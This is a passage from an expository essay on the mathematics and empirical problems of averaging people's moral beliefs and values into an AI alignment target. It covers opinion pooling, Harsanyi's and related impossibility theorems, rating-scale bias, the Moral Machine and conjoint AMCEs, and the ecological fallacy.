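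In the example of the lie, *p* is that the lie prevents serious harm, *q* is that such lies are permissible, and *r* is that this lie is permissible. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the three blocs' answers average to 2/3 for *p*, 2/3 for *q* and 1/3 for *r*. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) uses the same pattern to show that probabilities avoid the contradiction. One person could consistently hold these three averages as probabilities by giving a 1/3 chance each to *p* and *q* both being true, only *p* being true, and only *q* being true.

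Coherent probabilities pass the convexity test because the rules they follow are all limits or sums. Each probability has to be between 0 and 1, the probabilities of all the possibilities have to add up to 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible things is true has to be the sum of their separate probabilities.

The contradiction comes back if we round 2/3 up to "yes" and 1/3 down to "no". A single person who believed every claim they considered more than 50% likely would run into the same problem, so the rounding causes the contradiction. A model can avoid it by keeping the probabilities and deciding only at the end whether to help with the lie. Taking medians instead of means doesn't help, because the median of a list of ones and zeros is the majority answer.

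The averaged target is coherent, but nobody holds that view. Each bloc is certain of its answers, while the average is uncertain about all three propositions. The 2/3 for *q* started out as the share of respondents who accept it, and reading it as a degree of confidence treats disagreement among people as doubt within one mind.

### Linear pooling

Statisticians call a weighted average of people's probabilities *linear pooling*:

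$$P(A) = w_1P_1(A) + w_2P_2(A) + \cdots + w_nP_n(A)$$

The weights *w* can't be negative and have to add up to 1. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives an example in which three climate experts give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that the world will warm by more than one degree in the next 20 years. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.5.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that when there are at least three possible states of the world, linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of people's probabilities, is the only method that meets two conditions. The first is that the group's probability for a proposition depends only on the individuals' probabilities for that proposition. The second is that any opinion everyone shares becomes the group's opinion.

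Much of the proof is short. Take two incompatible propositions *A* and *B*, and let *x* and *y* be the lists of everyone's probabilities for them. The list for "*A* or *B*" is then *x* + *y*. Let *D* be the function that turns such a list into the group's probability. (It has to be the same function for every proposition, which one can show by setting one of the lists to zero.) The group's probabilities must add up as well, so

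$$D(x+y) = D(x) + D(y)$$

The only functions that do this and stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums. The weights total 1 because everyone gives a probability of 1 to something that is certainly true, so the group must too.

The same reasoning shows why yes-or-no answers lead to dictatorship. A person's weight is the group's answer when that person says 1 and everyone else says 0. If the group can only answer 0 or 1, each weight must be 0 or 1. Since the weights add up to 1, one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. Allowing intermediate answers lets several people share the influence.

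Under the theorem, each person needs the same weight on every proposition, so a developer can't give doctors more say on medical questions and everyone an equal say on moral ones without risking probabilities that don't add up. Linear pooling also rewards exaggeration. If the third climate expert reported 1 instead of 0.7, the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, closer to what the expert really thinks. Dietrich and List prove that every non-dictatorial method that preserves consensus has this weakness, unless people are judging only one proposition and its negation.

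The guarantee of coherence also assumes that each respondent is coherent. Pettigrew (2017) points out in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* that linear pooling of incoherent probabilities usually gives an incoherent result. Pettigrew proposes correcting this with the smallest change that makes the probabilities coherent.

### What linear pooling loses

Suppose two respondents both think *p* and *q* are independent. This is reasonable, because whether a particular man is dangerous has no bearing on whether lying to prevent harm is permissible. The first gives each proposition a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.1.

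| | *p* | *q* | Both | *q*, after learning *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Second respondent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

The pooled opinion gives *p* and *q* together a probability of 0.41, but if they were still unrelated it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose the man turns out to have a gun, so that *p* is certain. Updating the pooled opinion in the usual way gives *q* a probability of 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. A discovery about one man has made a moral principle much more credible, which neither respondent would accept. If both respondents learn about the gun before we average, *q* stays at 0.5.

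The pooled opinion behaves as if one of the two respondents were right about everything and we didn't know which. The gun is then evidence for the first respondent, and so for that respondent's ethics. This inference would make sense for two forecasters with the same kind of expertise, but it makes little sense when one question is factual and the other moral.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List partly defend averaging by arguing that nearly every other method also loses shared judgments of independence, and that some of those judgments are accidental and not worth keeping. But the judgment that *p* and *q* are independent is not accidental, because it reflects the difference between facts about a man and principles about lying.

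*Geometric pooling* avoids the problem with updating. For each complete state of the world, it raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. For the two respondents, it gives each of the four combinations of *p* and *q* a probability of 0.25, and *q* stays at 0.5 whether we pool before or after the gun appears. But the method fails for the three blocs. For every combination, at least one bloc is certain that it is false, so every product is 0 and the products can't be rescaled to add up to 1.

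Pettigrew also argues for linear pooling. If a group adopts anything else, there is an alternative opinion that every member expects to be more accurate, and Pettigrew thinks the adopted opinion then can't count as the group's. The choice between the methods depends partly on how the pooled opinion will be used. A developer who surveys people once and lets the model draw conclusions from new evidence has more reason to worry about updating than one who repeats the survey whenever something important changes.

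### Harsanyi's theorem about values

Moral views include values as well as beliefs, and there is a famous argument for averaging those too. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members choose between lotteries, meaning options with known probabilities of various outcomes. Each member's preferences maximise expected utility. That is, the member gives each outcome a number, its utility, and prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, weighted by the probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences work the same way, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

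$$U(x) = a_1U_1(x) + a_2U_2(x) + \cdots + a_nU_n(x) + b$$

The reason resembles the one for linear pooling. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for every member, the group must rank them equally, so its utility can depend only on the list of members' utilities. A half-and-half mix of two lotteries puts each member's expected utility, and the group's, halfway between the values for the original two. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this for all mixtures. With slightly stronger assumptions about unanimity, all the weights are positive. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group that departs only slightly from unanimous preferences still has a utility close to a weighted sum.

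Harsanyi's theorem is a much better argument for averaging moral values than the observation that the mean is close to everyone. It shows that any consistent group that respects unanimity has to do something like averaging. It doesn't determine the weights, which depend on how one person's utilities compare with another's. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler stress in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that the theorem also assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. They note that everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree about how to get them.

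### Averaging beliefs and values separately

When people disagree about both facts and values, averaging their beliefs and values separately can lead to a choice they all oppose. Suppose Ann and Bob are asked whether their country should hold a binding referendum on assisted dying. Both value having no referendum at 0. Ann supports assisted dying and is 90% sure it would win. She values a victory at +1 and a defeat, which would settle the matter for a generation, at −2. Bob opposes assisted dying and thinks it has a 10% chance of winning. He values a victory for it at −2 and a defeat at +1.

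| | Probability of a yes vote | Value of a yes | Value of a no | Expected value of a referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | +0.7 |
| Bob | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | +0.7 |
| Average of each column | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.7 |

Ann and Bob both want the referendum, but an agent with their average beliefs and average values calculates an expected value of 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5, so it rejects the referendum. The bottom row is incoherent for the same reason as Cournot's triangles. An expected value multiplies probabilities by values, and averaging doesn't preserve products. A developer can keep the average beliefs and values or the average conclusion, but not both, which is another form of the choice between premises and conclusions.

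Changing the weights doesn't help much. If Ann has the same weight for beliefs and for values, the averaged agent approves of the referendum only when her weight is above about 82% or below about 18%, so one person dominates. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a more general result in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief everyone shares and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. Under these conditions, the group's beliefs must always be those of one particular member.

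Mongin proved in 1995 that if people differ enough in their beliefs and values, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must take its beliefs or its values from one person. Under a stricter version of unanimity, even taking them from one person doesn't work. Neither result assumes that the group combines beliefs and values separately. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) examines people whose beliefs are too imprecise for exact probabilities. If their perceptions of the uncertainty differ even slightly, a planner who respects every unanimous preference must follow one person's preferences.

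### Whether unanimity deserves respect

Perhaps the averaged agent is right to refuse. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls unanimity spurious when people agree on a preference but not on their reasons for it. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the country's old way of life. The other group wants the old way of life to survive and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge, so the observer has to look at people's reasons. Because those reasons conflict, the unanimous preference doesn't support building the bridge, although that is no argument against it either.

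There is a stronger reason to refuse in Ann and Bob's case. Whichever side wins the referendum, one of them gains 1 and the other loses 2. If their units are comparable, the referendum does more harm than good by their own values, whatever the probabilities. They both want it only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the likely result. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a panel of experts with the same problem, and thought it correct to follow the averages rather than the experts' unanimous advice.

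But Mongin's definition seems too broad. The legislators who all wanted to protect a habitat also had different reasons, but those reasons could all be good at once. Ann's and Bob's forecasts can't both be close to the truth, which is a much better reason to discount what they agree on.

Metschl, in *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, describes a test by the philosopher Isaac Levi that separates such cases. A preference counts only if people would keep it after replacing their own probabilities with anyone else's in the group. With Bob's probabilities, Ann would expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.7 from the referendum, so her preference fails the test. Metschl doubts that this settles the matter, because people may insist on their unanimous choice even when they know they disagree about all the reasons for it. If a chatbot refused a request from both its users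 because their reasons conflicted, it would have to justify the refusal.

Gilboa and colleagues instead require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only when the members also agree on the probabilities of all the relevant outcomes. Under this weaker condition the impossibility disappears, and the group's beliefs and values must both be weighted sums of its members'. This supports averaging beliefs and values separately, but it doesn't solve the problem with updating. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives a case in which two gentlemen both want to fight a duel, and each is confident of winning. An agent with their average beliefs and values opposes the duel at first. Everyone then learns that the second gentleman doesn't have a superior weapon. If the agent updates its own beliefs, the duel's expected value becomes +0.08 and the agent approves, but if the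 gentlemen update theirs and we average again, the value is −0.19 and the agent still opposes it. Dietrich proves that, under modest conditions, a group can avoid such conflicts only by averaging values linearly and beliefs geometrically.

### Absolute prohibitions

All of this assumes that values are finite numbers that can be traded off against each other. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover people who believe that certain acts, such as torture, are wrong whatever the benefits. The theorem assumes expected utility, which requires that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Someone with a strict prohibition rejects this, because no benefit makes up for even a small chance of the forbidden act.

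Giving a forbidden act a value of minus infinity makes the average minus infinity too, however small the weight of the respondent who forbids it, so one respondent in a million can forbid the act for everybody. If another respondent considers the same act an absolute duty, both doing it and not doing it average to minus infinity, and the average can't guide the decision.

A rating scale avoids infinities by capping how wrong an act can be rated, so it can't represent an absolute prohibition. On the scale from 0 to 4 that Kirgis used, someone who thinks torture is never justified may answer 4, "extremely wrong", and so may someone who thinks it is very bad but sometimes justified. Even if every respondent thinks torture is never justified, the average is still 4, and a model that adds up wrongs could count five wrongs rated 1 as worse than torture. A developer could record prohibitions separately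 as yes-or-no rules, but majorities can support rules that conflict, as they did for the chatbot asked about the job search.

### Averaging as a way of finding the truth

The strongest case for averages treats moral opinions as estimates of a moral truth. The eighteenth-century version is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose people independently answer a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. With a 60% chance each, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With a 40% chance, the figures are 25% and 2%, so the majority in a large group of slightly unreliable people is almost always wrong.

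For numerical answers, the counterpart is the identity behind the mean as a compromise, rearranged and with the true value *θ* as the target:

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of a crowd's mean answer equals the average person's squared error minus the diversity of their answers. If the correct rating for the girl with the car is 3, the nine people who rated her have an average squared error of 3.89 and a diversity of 3.28, so their mean has a squared error of only 0.61. If the correct rating is 4, the mean's squared error is 3.16, about half the average person's 6.44. But four of the nine people answered exactly 4, so the mean is less accurate than their answers.

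The identity needs no assumptions, and for that reason it proves less than it seems to. It holds for any number we choose to call the truth. It also guarantees only that the crowd does at least as well as its average member, who may be far off. For the crowd to be accurate, people's errors have to cancel. Suppose everyone's errors have the same variance *σ*², any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, and the whole population is off by *b* on average. The expected squared error of the mean is then

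$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding respondents shrinks only the last term. With a correlation of 0.2 between people's errors and no shared bias, the average of a million judgments is no more accurate than the average of five independent ones.

Moral opinions probably don't meet these conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* says the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems is that an objectively correct answer exists. Many philosophers deny that moral questions have such answers, and without them there is no error for averaging to reduce. Even if there is a moral truth, people get their moral views from parents, religions and media that they share with millions of others, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. We also can't easily check whether people tend to be right, because no later event shows whether a moral judgment was correct,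 as it does for a forecast.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are also in fundamental tension. People who have all seen the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, so their judgments aren't independent. We can restore independence by considering only cases with that evidence, but in those cases most people are probably wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore regard the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as an artefact of unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

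Even when a crowd has good information, averaging its judgments may not be the best way to use it. In an example from Mongin, one ball in ten in an urn is white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. They are asked how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball says 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, the average is 10%. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number was certainly even. Similarly, if several experts have separate evidence and each estimates 90%, their combined evidence supports a figure above 90%. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth.

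The defence works best for the factual part of a moral question, such as how often men like the woman's visitor turn violent, because respondents have different experiences and somebody can eventually check the answer. It is weaker for *q*, the principle that lying to prevent serious harm is permissible. Nor is people's being fairly reliable enough to make it hold for all connected questions at once. Suppose *p* and *q* are both true, and each person has an independent 65% chance of being right about each. List's result about unrelated premises implies that the majority in a large survey will then almost certainly be right about *p* and *q* but wrong about *r*. Contradictory majorities are a sign of such an error. A developer can detect them without knowing the moral truth, but can't tell from them which majority answer is wrong.

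## How rating scales and question design shape the average

When researchers average one person's rating of 4 and another's rating of 2 to get 3, they assume that the steps on the scale are equal, so that moving from 2 to 3 is as big a change of opinion as moving from 3 to 4. They also assume that both people use the numbers in the same way. Both assumptions hold for probabilities, because 0.6 is twice 0.3 whoever reports it. But people giving ratings see only an ordered list of labels, such as "not at all relevant" and "extremely relevant", and the order doesn't guarantee that the steps are equal or that everyone uses them in the same way.

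### Ratings that only show an order

A scale is *ordinal* if its numbers show which answers are higher but not by how much. Suppose two people rate two values from 1 to 5. They give value X a 1 and a 5, and value Y a 2 and a 3, so X has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. A researcher could equally well number the five steps 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5, which keeps them in the same order. With the same answers, X still averages 3, but Y's ratings become 3 and 4, so Y now has the higher average, 3.5 to 3.

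When X's ratings are 1 and 5 and Y's are 2 and 3, X has the higher average only if the distance from 3 to 5 is larger than the distance from 1 to 2. The respondents' answers contain no information about which distance is larger. But if X's ratings were 3 and 5 and Y's were 2 and 4, X would lead under any numbering that kept the ratings in the same order.

In 2018 the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke reported on articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned this kind of scale. Every article that analysed ordinal ratings had treated them as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can create false differences, hide real ones, and even reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several items doesn't solve the problem, so moral foundation scores have it too. They recommend a model that assumes each person has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale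 and that these opinions follow a bell curve. The model estimates the points on the scale where people switch from one answer to the next.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that such a model doesn't settle the matter either. In happiness surveys, stretching the upper end of the underlying scale doesn't affect how well the model fits people's answers, but it can change which group is happier on average. This is always possible unless happiness varies equally within the two groups. Bond and Lang used this method to reverse well-known findings in nine areas of happiness research.

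One reply is to compare medians, because stretching the scale never changes which of two medians is higher. Another is that people seem to space the numbers fairly evenly. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people's ratings of their feelings predict whether they later leave a job or a partner, and that the relationship is close to a straight line, which is decent evidence that the steps on those scales are about equal. Averages of moral ratings need similar support, such as evidence that a one-point difference in loyalty ratings goes with about the same difference in behaviour at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

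### People who use the same scale differently

Even when the steps on a scale are equal, two people with the same opinion may give different ratings. Some people agree with almost any statement, some prefer the ends of the scale, and some avoid them. Psychologists call these habits *response styles*. On the MFQ-2, the revised moral foundations questionnaire, someone who agrees readily will score high on all six foundations.

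Even with a good translation, countries' average scores can be compared only if the questionnaire meets three conditions. The items have to group into the same foundations in every country, and each item has to reflect its foundation equally strongly in all of them. People who care equally about a foundation, such as loyalty, also have to give the same ratings on average in every country. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, and the last condition is usually the hardest to meet. Outside Western countries, the items in the original questionnaire often did not group cleanly into the same foundations.

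The mean loyalty score is 2.66 in Japan and 4.42 in Egypt. A preference for middle answers, which researchers have found among Japanese students, can't explain the gap, because it would pull Japan's mean up towards 3. If Egyptians agree with statements more readily, that could explain part of the gap, although 1.76 points would be a lot for a response style alone.

Researchers often correct for a general habit of agreeing by subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings. This also removes real differences between people. After the correction, libertarians, who score low on every moral foundation, could look much the same as the religious left, who score high on all of them.

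### The Moral Machine

Researchers can avoid rating scales by asking people to choose between two outcomes. The largest moral survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018, *The Moral Machine experiment*). Visitors chose whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, with different characters dying in each case. In one dilemma, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

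A session had 13 such dilemmas, which varied nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, lawful crossing or jaywalking, and staying on course or swerving.

For each factor, Awad and colleagues reported an *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. For age, it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{young}} = \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - \Pr(\text{spared} \mid \text{old})$$

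averaged over respondents and over everything else that varied in the dilemmas. A value of 1 means that people always spared the young, −1 that they always spared the old, and 0 that age made no difference on average. The result was 0.49. In dilemmas with young characters on one side and old ones on the other, this means that people spared the young about 74.5% of the time. Preferences for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer were also strong, while those for sparing women and pedestrians were weak.

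The figure of 74.5% doesn't reveal whether three quarters of people always spare the young or everyone does so three quarters of the time.

The respondents were volunteers, and each country counted in proportion to how many of its residents visited the site. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents had between 101 and 448,125 each. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries with different patterns of preferences. But among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, no preference reversed direction when respondents were split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion.

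Awad and colleagues noted that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, and said that governments need not follow public opinion on this. But they warned of a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children.

Other researchers have since used the averages as a benchmark for language models. *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) scores each model by the straight-line distance between its nine effects and the human ones, so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.85, GPT-3.5 1.02 and Llama 2 1.23. These models are now old, but under the same scoring method, any model that ignored age, as the German rule requires, would be at least 0.49 away from the human averages for that reason alone.

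### An average that most respondents oppose

Political scientists use the same measure, the AMCE, to study elections. They show people pairs of invented candidates who differ in sex, party and other features, and calculate how much each feature helps a candidate. Many have read a positive effect as a sign that most voters prefer the feature. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) proved that this inference can be wrong, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. The AMCE combines how many people prefer a feature with how strongly they prefer it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

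Suppose five people judge dilemmas in which a car must hit either a young or an old pedestrian, each of whom is crossing lawfully or jaywalking. Three care mostly about the law and would spare the young pedestrian if both or neither are jaywalking. The other two always spare the old one.

| Dilemma | Spare the young | Spare the old |
|---|---|---|
| Both cross lawfully | 3 | 2 |
| Both jaywalk | 3 | 2 |
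| Only the old person jaywalks | 3 | 2 |
| Only the young person jaywalks | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 11 |

The young are spared in 9 of 20 decisions, or 45%, so the AMCE for being young is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. This means that, on average, these people prefer to spare the old. Yet three of the five prefer to spare the young when nothing else differs, and a majority would spare the young in three of the four dilemmas. The average is negative because two people spare the old in every dilemma, while the other three also do so whenever the law favours the old.

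The result also depends on which dilemmas the researchers choose. If both pedestrians always had the same legal status, these five people would spare the young 60% of the time, and the effect would be +0.20. The effect becomes negative when the pedestrians differ in legal status in more than a third of the dilemmas.

The Moral Machine's result for age probably isn't misleading in this way. Suppose that the other features are balanced between the two sides, and that nobody who favours the old, other things equal, spares the young more than half the time. The AMCE is then at most 0 among these people and at most 1 among everyone else. The average can't be higher than the share of people who favour the young, so at least 49% must favour them. The share could be that low only if all of them spared the young whatever else was at stake. The same argument proves almost nothing about weak effects,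 because an effect of 0.1 is compatible with a large majority on either side.

In his meeting slides *Conjoint Controversy*, the political scientist Kosuke Imai (2020) sets out the debate between Abramson and colleagues and their critics Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto. The critics accept the mathematics but reply that the AMCE was always meant to measure how much a feature changes a candidate's average share of the vote, and that strength of preference ought to count for this. Suppose nearly all voters would slightly prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical. Real candidates always differ in other ways, so handedness hardly affects anyone's vote. An AMCE close to zero reflects this small effect, which the size of the majority does not show. Imai says the two sides disagree only about which quantity is useful.

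This defence is good for predicting vote shares but less convincing for choosing a moral target, because whether two people with strong views should outweigh three with weak ones is itself a moral question. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities also lets strong preferences count for more, but the AMCE only captures how much a person cares about one feature compared with the others in the survey. Someone who would be distraught at every outcome has no more influence on the AMCE than someone who barely cares about any of them.

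### Adding the option of equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave people no option to say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Roughly half had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should save, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

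Perhaps people liked the third option because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. So in a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred to allow a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, over one that also considered personal features.

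The forced answers show which way people lean if a car has to take sex into account, and the strong majority for women suggests that the Moral Machine's weak effect reflects a mild preference that many people share. But nearly everyone in the first study would rather the car didn't act on that preference, and no method of averaging can recover that opinion from a questionnaire that gave people no way to express it.

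### A model of each respondent, averaged

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the Moral Machine data into something very close to an average moral agent. They described each outcome by 23 features, including how many characters of each type it involved and whether they were crossing legally. For each of 1,303,778 respondents, they then estimated a list of weights *β*, one for each feature. According to their model, respondent *i* prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* with probability

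$$\Pr(x \succ z) = \Phi\left(\beta_i^{\top}(x - z)\right), \qquad \hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

Here Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The second formula averages everyone's weights. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores each outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. The averaging happens in advance because a car can't run 1.3 million models in a split second.

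Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the averaged weights give the closest match, within this type of model, to the average of the respondents' utilities. They also proved that any standard voting rule would accept the highest-scoring outcome as a winner, so there is no need to argue about which rule to use. Finally, they proved that if some of the other outcomes are removed, the system still picks the same one.

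The guarantees about voting apply only to imaginary voters generated by the averaged model, so they are weaker than they sound. These voters all have the same weights and differ only through random noise. In the model, disagreement is therefore error around a single position, much as it was for Quetelet. The imaginary voters can't produce a majority cycle like the one about the colleague's job search, which can arise when real respondents hold three conflicting rankings.

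Noothigattu and colleagues checked what the averaging lost by comparing the system's choices with a vote among the separate models of individual respondents. The two agreed in 98.2% of 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes, and in 95.1% of those with ten. High agreement doesn't show that the individual models were right. In simulations with only ten features, models based on 30 choices per person led to the correct group decision 84.3% of the time. The real data had about 14 choices per person for 23 features.

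Fourteen choices are usually too few to determine 23 weights. Many sets of weights will generally predict all of a person's answers correctly, and multiplying such a set by ten improves the fit because it makes those answers more probable. The size of a person's weights then depends heavily on when the fitting procedure stops, yet it determines how much that person counts in the average. Response styles cause a similar problem, since someone who uses the ends of a scale shifts the mean more than someone with the same opinion who doesn't.

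Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, set this problem aside by giving everyone's weights the same overall size. They modeled a population with a majority and a minority, each with its own set of weights, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the two disagree. This rate depends on the angle between the two sets of weights. For a minority of 30%, their model gives these results.

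| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 83% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups disagree more. It still does better under averaging than under a vote on each dilemma, where a united majority would win every dispute. But this advantage depends on honest reporting. If the majority knows what the minority will report, it can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own view. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever both groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute.

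Picking one person at random and using that person's weights would remove the incentive to exaggerate and give the minority its proportionate share of influence. But the outcome would depend on luck, and Feffer and colleagues don't consider this method satisfactory. They would rather have groups discuss their disagreements than only combine their views with a formula.

The system was a proof of concept for self-driving cars and is now mainly of historical interest. Some of its creators also worked on a version that helped a charity in Pittsburgh decide where to send donated food, using the judgments of a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. The method needs a short list of features that covers every morally relevant difference between the options, which is feasible for food deliveries but not for everything people ask a chatbot.

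### Judging a robot or the engineers behind it

A survey about AI also has to specify whose conduct people are judging. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a story about four miners on a runaway train. The train will hit a wall and kill them unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. A repairman stands at the switch in one version, and an advanced repair robot in another. A third version adds that the company's engineers programmed the robot. The fourth tells the same story as the third but asks whether the engineers may program the robot to divert the train, and whether they should.

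| Whom people judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. Mentioning the programmers reduced approval of the robot by about ten percentage points on both questions, and differences that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.029 and 0.008). The engineers and the repairman differed by about eight points on both questions, but the evidence for this difference is weaker, with *p*-values near the conventional limit of 0.05 (0.050 and 0.058). The gap between the repairman and the programmed robot on whether the train should be diverted could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.233).

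Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but dislike making it a standing rule, or that they may object to letting a machine make such decisions at all. When participants explained their answers, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots aren't moral agents, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without its programmers.

More than 60% approved in every version, so a developer who used the majority answer would get the same target each time, but one who matched the percentages would get a target that varied between versions. The question about the engineers is closest to the decision a developer faces, but most moral surveys ask about people.

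The choice between "permissible" and "should" also affects the answers. Of the 1,002 participants, 89 said that diverting the train was impermissible but should be done. This is a contradiction on the usual meanings of the words, but Chen and Xie offer a more charitable reading, in which the duty to save lives outweighs the ban on killing without cancelling it. If they are right, a coherence check that rejected all such answers would exclude a considered moral view along with careless answers.

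Chen and Xie also asked everyone how important each moral foundation is for judging human behaviour and for judging AI. In all four groups, people rated purity as more important for AI, by 1.33 to 1.85 points on average. The gap was largest among those who had just read about the repairman and smallest among those who had read about the robot without its programmers (*p* = 0.002). This analysis was exploratory, and individuals varied a lot. But a developer who took the purity score from an ordinary moral questionnaire would be using the standard people apply to each other, which may be well below the one they apply to AI.

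## What group averages do not show about individuals

Large moral surveys often report one mean per country, such as the MFQ-2's loyalty scores of 4.42 for Egypt and 2.66 for Japan. Researchers who compare these means may find that countries with high loyalty scores also have high purity scores. People who care more about loyalty may also care more about purity, but the country averages can't establish this. Inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages is called the *ecological fallacy*.

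*Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) traces the point to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1939 and the name to the sociologist Hanan Selvin in 1958. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration between those dates.

### Robinson's census figures

Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used 1930 US census figures for 97 million people aged ten or over to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth. He calculated each correlation across individuals, then across states and regions using the percentages for each area.

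| | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.12 | −0.53 | −0.62 |

Black Americans were more often illiterate than white Americans (16.3% against 2.7%), but most people in both groups could read, so race was a poor guide to whether a particular person was literate. State percentages make the connection between race and illiteracy look almost four times as strong as it was among individuals.

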